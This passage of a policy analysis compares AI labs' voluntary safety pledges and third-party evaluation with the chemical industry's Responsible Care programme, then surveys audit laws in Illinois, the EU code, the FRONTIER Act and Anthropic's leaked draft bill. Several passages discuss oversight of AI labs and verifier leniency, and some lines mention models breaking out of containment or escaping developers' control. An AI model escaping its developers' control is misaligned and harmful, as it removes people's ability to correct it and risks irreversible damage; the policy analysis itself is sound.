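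The programme is still large, with nearly 1,200 facilities undergoing outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The association also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but it doesn't compare them with other companies. That comparison matters because, in King and Lenox's data, members' emissions also fell in the 1990s, but more slowly than those of non-members.

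### Rewards from customers, investors and regulators

None of these studies measured whether members sold more or earned higher prices, so the evidence on rewards is indirect. Some customers asked for ISO 14001 certification, which companies around the world already recognised. Phillips says this demand was a reason for creating a version that combined ISO 14001 with Responsible Care, so that companies could avoid a second audit. If customers had valued Responsible Care itself, they would probably have asked for it.

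King and Lenox report that some managers of socially responsible investment funds rewarded companies that adopted trade association standards, but they don't say by how much. The clearest reward came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which ran a voluntary recognition scheme for facilities with good environmental records. Under an agreement described in EPA's *Performance Track Signs Agreement with ACC & SOCMA*, the agency accepted Responsible Care certification as meeting one of the scheme's requirements and simplified the application. Phillips adds that good performance made the association's lobbying more persuasive. This benefited the whole industry, including members that made little effort.

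### How far AI labs resemble chemical companies

AI labs have reasons to act together similar to those of chemical companies. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll distrusted the leaders of AI companies, so one lab's accident could damage the others, as the Bhopal disaster damaged other chemical companies. The labs also fear regulation, but antitrust law makes it risky for them to discipline each other. Outside checks are expensive in both industries, and a startup would struggle to host a team of evaluators just as SOCMA's smallest members struggled to run a safety department.

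The accidents study also suggests which promises labs are most likely to keep without supervision. A lab has good reason to protect its model weights, because it loses its own secrets if someone steals them, but less reason to guard against harms that fall mostly on people outside it.

But there are far fewer frontier labs than chemical companies. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that in a small group one or two members may care enough about a shared benefit to contribute more than their share. Anthropic could be such a member. Journalists and researchers can also notice a laggard more easily among a handful of labs than among 1,500 companies.

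In that respect the labs are closer to America's nuclear power companies, which also regulate themselves through an industry body. King and Lenox report the view that this body greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The body twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. But the labs compete fiercely, whereas regulation left the nuclear companies with little reason to compete.

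AI products also change much faster than chemical plants. A plant may run in much the same way for years, so a three-year certificate is reasonable. A lab may launch a new model every few months, so a test of one model would soon be out of date, though a check on how the lab decides to release its models would last longer.

Certification in the chemical industry resembles the White House accord, under which an auditor assesses a lab's controls. METR's team at Anthropic can examine what the models and the company do, so the disappointing results of certification are weaker evidence about that arrangement than about the accord.

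King and Lenox could detect free riding only because factories had to report their emissions every year in the same units. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI labs don't publish a comparable yearly figure, and the disasters that worry Amodei may not be preceded by smaller harms that researchers could count. A lab that joined a safety programme and then did very little could therefore go unnoticed for longer than a chemical company, unless evaluators inside several labs recorded the same kinds of incident in the same way.

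## Laws that would require every large lab to be audited

Responsible Care could require audits only of its members, and a company could leave to avoid them. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that will require the largest AI labs to hire auditors, and members of Congress have proposed a stricter one. Laws like these would cover Google, Meta and xAI, which haven't promised to embed evaluators. They would also remove any advantage Anthropic gained by volunteering first.

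### What a law would change for the two labs

If a law makes both labs in the two-lab example accept evaluators, each earns 46, the same as if B had copied A voluntarily. Lab A earned 56 when it alone accepted evaluators, so a lab whose pledge is winning customers earns less once the law binds its rival.

The law helps Lab A if the pledge was losing it customers. Suppose evaluation attracts buyers worth 3, but the delay it causes sends buyers worth 8 to Lab B's newer model. Lab A earns 50 + 3 − 8 − 4 = 41 and Lab B earns 55. If both labs have to wait for their evaluators, neither takes buyers from the other and both earn 46.

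But Lab A could also drop its pledge, and then both labs would earn 50. A lab that cared only about profit would prefer that to a law that leaves it with 46. If Lab A lobbies for compulsory evaluation anyway, it probably either values the evaluation or expects some other benefit from the law.

The law might, for example, drive a smaller competitor out of business. Suppose Lab C earns 5 and evaluation would cost it 4, like the others. If it closes and its customers split evenly between A and B, those two labs earn 48.5 each, still less than the 50 each earned before. They gain only if the competitors that close were earning more than 8 in total.

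### Disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). It requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report incidents. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

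Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

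The Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a lab follows a framework that the lab wrote itself. Certification in the chemical industry had the same weakness. The phrase "reasonably necessary" also leaves room for argument about, say, the records of a training run. The Illinois audit is therefore closer to the White House accord than to Anthropic's pledge.

Unlike the accord, SB 315 requires a published report, so by 2029 a buyer should be able to compare reports on every large lab. The law also makes large developers set up an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and summarise those concerns for their directors every quarter.

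Two California bills from 2025 address AI audits, but neither, as introduced, would have required a lab to hire an auditor. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would let private organisations overseen by the state certify AI developers. The original version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits, which would have rewarded them for volunteering whether or not customers noticed. AB 1405, by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make AI auditors enroll with the state and follow standards of conduct.

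### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act.

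The code's chapter on safety and security asks companies to test such a model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a lot because the field has only a few dozen organisations. The code also asks companies to give outside evaluators free access to released models so that they can look for new dangers.

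Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Whether a company signed was a poor guide to what it did next. Meta, which refused to sign, expanded its outside testing in 2026, while xAI, which signed the safety chapter, became less open about its own. The European Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026 at the earliest, so both companies were behaving much as they would have under a voluntary pledge.

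### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its demands grow with the size of the company, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
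| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The revenue and spending tests count affiliates, so SpaceX's revenue would probably count towards xAI's.

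The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the verifier has to judge whether the lab's precautions are good enough as well as whether the lab follows them. It can see unredacted records at any time. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order and up to 90 days under a renewable final order. A company that violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day.

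The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines precautions as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Read literally, a model worth $1 trillion to the world would pass with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $500 billion. Few people would accept that risk from a nuclear plant, and no one has a reliable way to calculate the probability of such damage.

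The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, check that they are independent of the AI industry, and revoke the licence of any verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned the lab and recommended an adequate fix. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has promoted this system, argues that competing verifiers can keep their methods up to date better than Congress can. But labs choose and pay their verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing a licence is meant to discourage leniency, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might work for years before being caught.

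Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them.

### Where the federal bill stood in December 2026

Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised bill that would expand independent verification and let officials order a lab to fix inadequate safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent, which Fathom had asked for in July.

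The largest change in Trahan's revision is that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary lists the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

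The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has preferred voluntary promises, and in February his staff helped to stop a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. They called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

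The Illinois audit is the only one American labs can plan for. If Congress had passed the July version of the bill in December 2026, federal audits would have begun by the end of 2027, only weeks before the Illinois audits.

### What Anthropic asked for in June and in October

In June 2026, three months before he promised to embed evaluators, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He said Anthropic had earlier supported only disclosure laws because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and badly aimed rules could have done more harm than good. Mythos had changed his mind, and he now wanted qualified third parties to test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and the government to be able to block a model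 that failed.

Anthropic published a framework with Dario Amodei's essay. It would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them if they train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A rating system would help assign evaluators, to stop labs from picking the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also wrote that Congress should override state laws only if the federal system is at least as strict.

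In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Anthropic said the draft put its June ideas into legislative language, but it was weaker in several ways than both those ideas and the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | The Commerce Department licenses them | Evaluators register with the department and certify themselves |
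| Who can stop a dangerous model | The commerce secretary, whose order the lab can then challenge | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| Who can tighten the standards later | Mostly the Commerce Department | Congress |
| State laws on frontier AI | Bars new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar, and also aims to stop states from suspending a model |

To block a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The judge wouldn't defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the lab, according to Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained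 that the bill didn't require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a more balanced verdict from Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. Under the draft, he said, auditors would work continuously and have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act. But he warned that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

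A law that let each lab choose any self-certified evaluator would make every lab claim outside evaluation without making the evaluations equal. Anthropic could still host METR for months while a rival paid for a short visit, which is the cheap look-alike pledge from the two-lab example.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. The company was still working on how to prevent labs from seeking out lenient evaluators. He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it. The draft did let a court stop a lab from using a model internally, and it required labs to report a model that broke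 out of containment.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, welcomed the rule on internal use but thought the reply missed the point. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model before a court hearing, because a model escaping its developers' control could do irreversible damage while a judge hears arguments. He noted that the government had already done this when it made Anthropic restrict Fable 5, but with no formal procedure for challenging the order.

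### An industry body like the brokers' regulator

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed another route, a standards body led by the United States and similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by a federal agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine them or ban them from the business. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The talks had begun before Amodei's September essay.

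FINRA works because a firm that sells shares to the public generally has to join, and expulsion can end its business. Responsible Care could also expel members, but an expelled chemical company could keep making chemicals. A standards body for AI would therefore need a law behind it, or at least a large customer, such as the federal government, that bought only from its members.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wanted rules that require labs to fix what testers find, and a clear division of responsibility, so that evaluation doesn't become "a checkbox exercise".

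### Which labs supported what

Anthropic and OpenAI both helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called this "reverse federalism", because matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acted. On 15 September he backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessment, the first time OpenAI had supported a federal rule of this kind. The company hadn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

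The bill would give a verifier access to unredacted records at any time. Two months later, OpenAI gave its own assessors much less access, with a set scope for each project. Supporting the law while offering less voluntarily can be consistent, because in the example with delays, a lab loses 9 by accepting evaluation alone but only 4 if its rival must accept it too. OpenAI's support for the law therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do without one.

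Google's main contribution was Hassabis's proposal. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections, then withdrew $25 million. Mowshowitz says the money was meant to oppose regulation, and thinks the withdrawal shows that such spending had become less attractive. xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That law was broader than the frontier safety laws, so the lawsuit is weaker evidence of Musk's view of audits than his proposal that rival labs test each other's models.

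### Binding rivals or holding back smaller ones

The generous explanation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for these laws is that labs that accept evaluators want their competitors to bear the same cost. Amodei has effectively said this by asking governments to require other labs to match his pledge. His June essay also fits, since he wanted compulsory testing before Anthropic had an embedded evaluator to pay for. If a pledge wins customers, requiring rivals to match it costs the lab money, so he probably either expected to win few customers or cared more about safety than sales.

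The thresholds in these laws are strong evidence against the suspicion that large labs want rules that small rivals can't afford. A startup with $40 million in revenue would face neither the Illinois audit nor the federal one. The FRONTIER Act would require only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years to retain a verifier. Anthropic's June framework would cover a startup with no sales that spent over $1 billion a year on research, but such a company can afford an auditor.

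The suspicion that labs want to escape state law is better founded. Anthropic's draft would have overridden laws that the company says it helped to pass. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that under the standard Anthropic set in June, it shouldn't have asked for this in exchange for a federal law weaker than its own framework. Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, gives an ordinary reason to want one rule instead of several, arguing that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But that doesn't require blocking stricter states, because every lab could follow the strictest state's rules.

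Neither explanation accounts for the weakest part of Anthropic's draft, which is that it makes it hard for the government to stop a model. A lab that wanted to bind its rivals would want a strong regulator. A lab that wanted to crush startups wouldn't care who issued the order. A better explanation is that Anthropic fears the government after its conflicts with the Defense and Commerce Departments earlier in the year. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit powers that a hostile president could easily abuse. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put protecting itself ahead of giving the government the power to bind everyone.

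On the evidence so far, Anthropic wants its rivals audited but wants firm limits on who can act on the results. Bullock expects members of Congress to introduce more ambitious bills on embedded auditors in the coming months and hopes Anthropic will support them. Those bills would also test OpenAI, because they could require the employee-level access it promised in September but didn't deliver in November.
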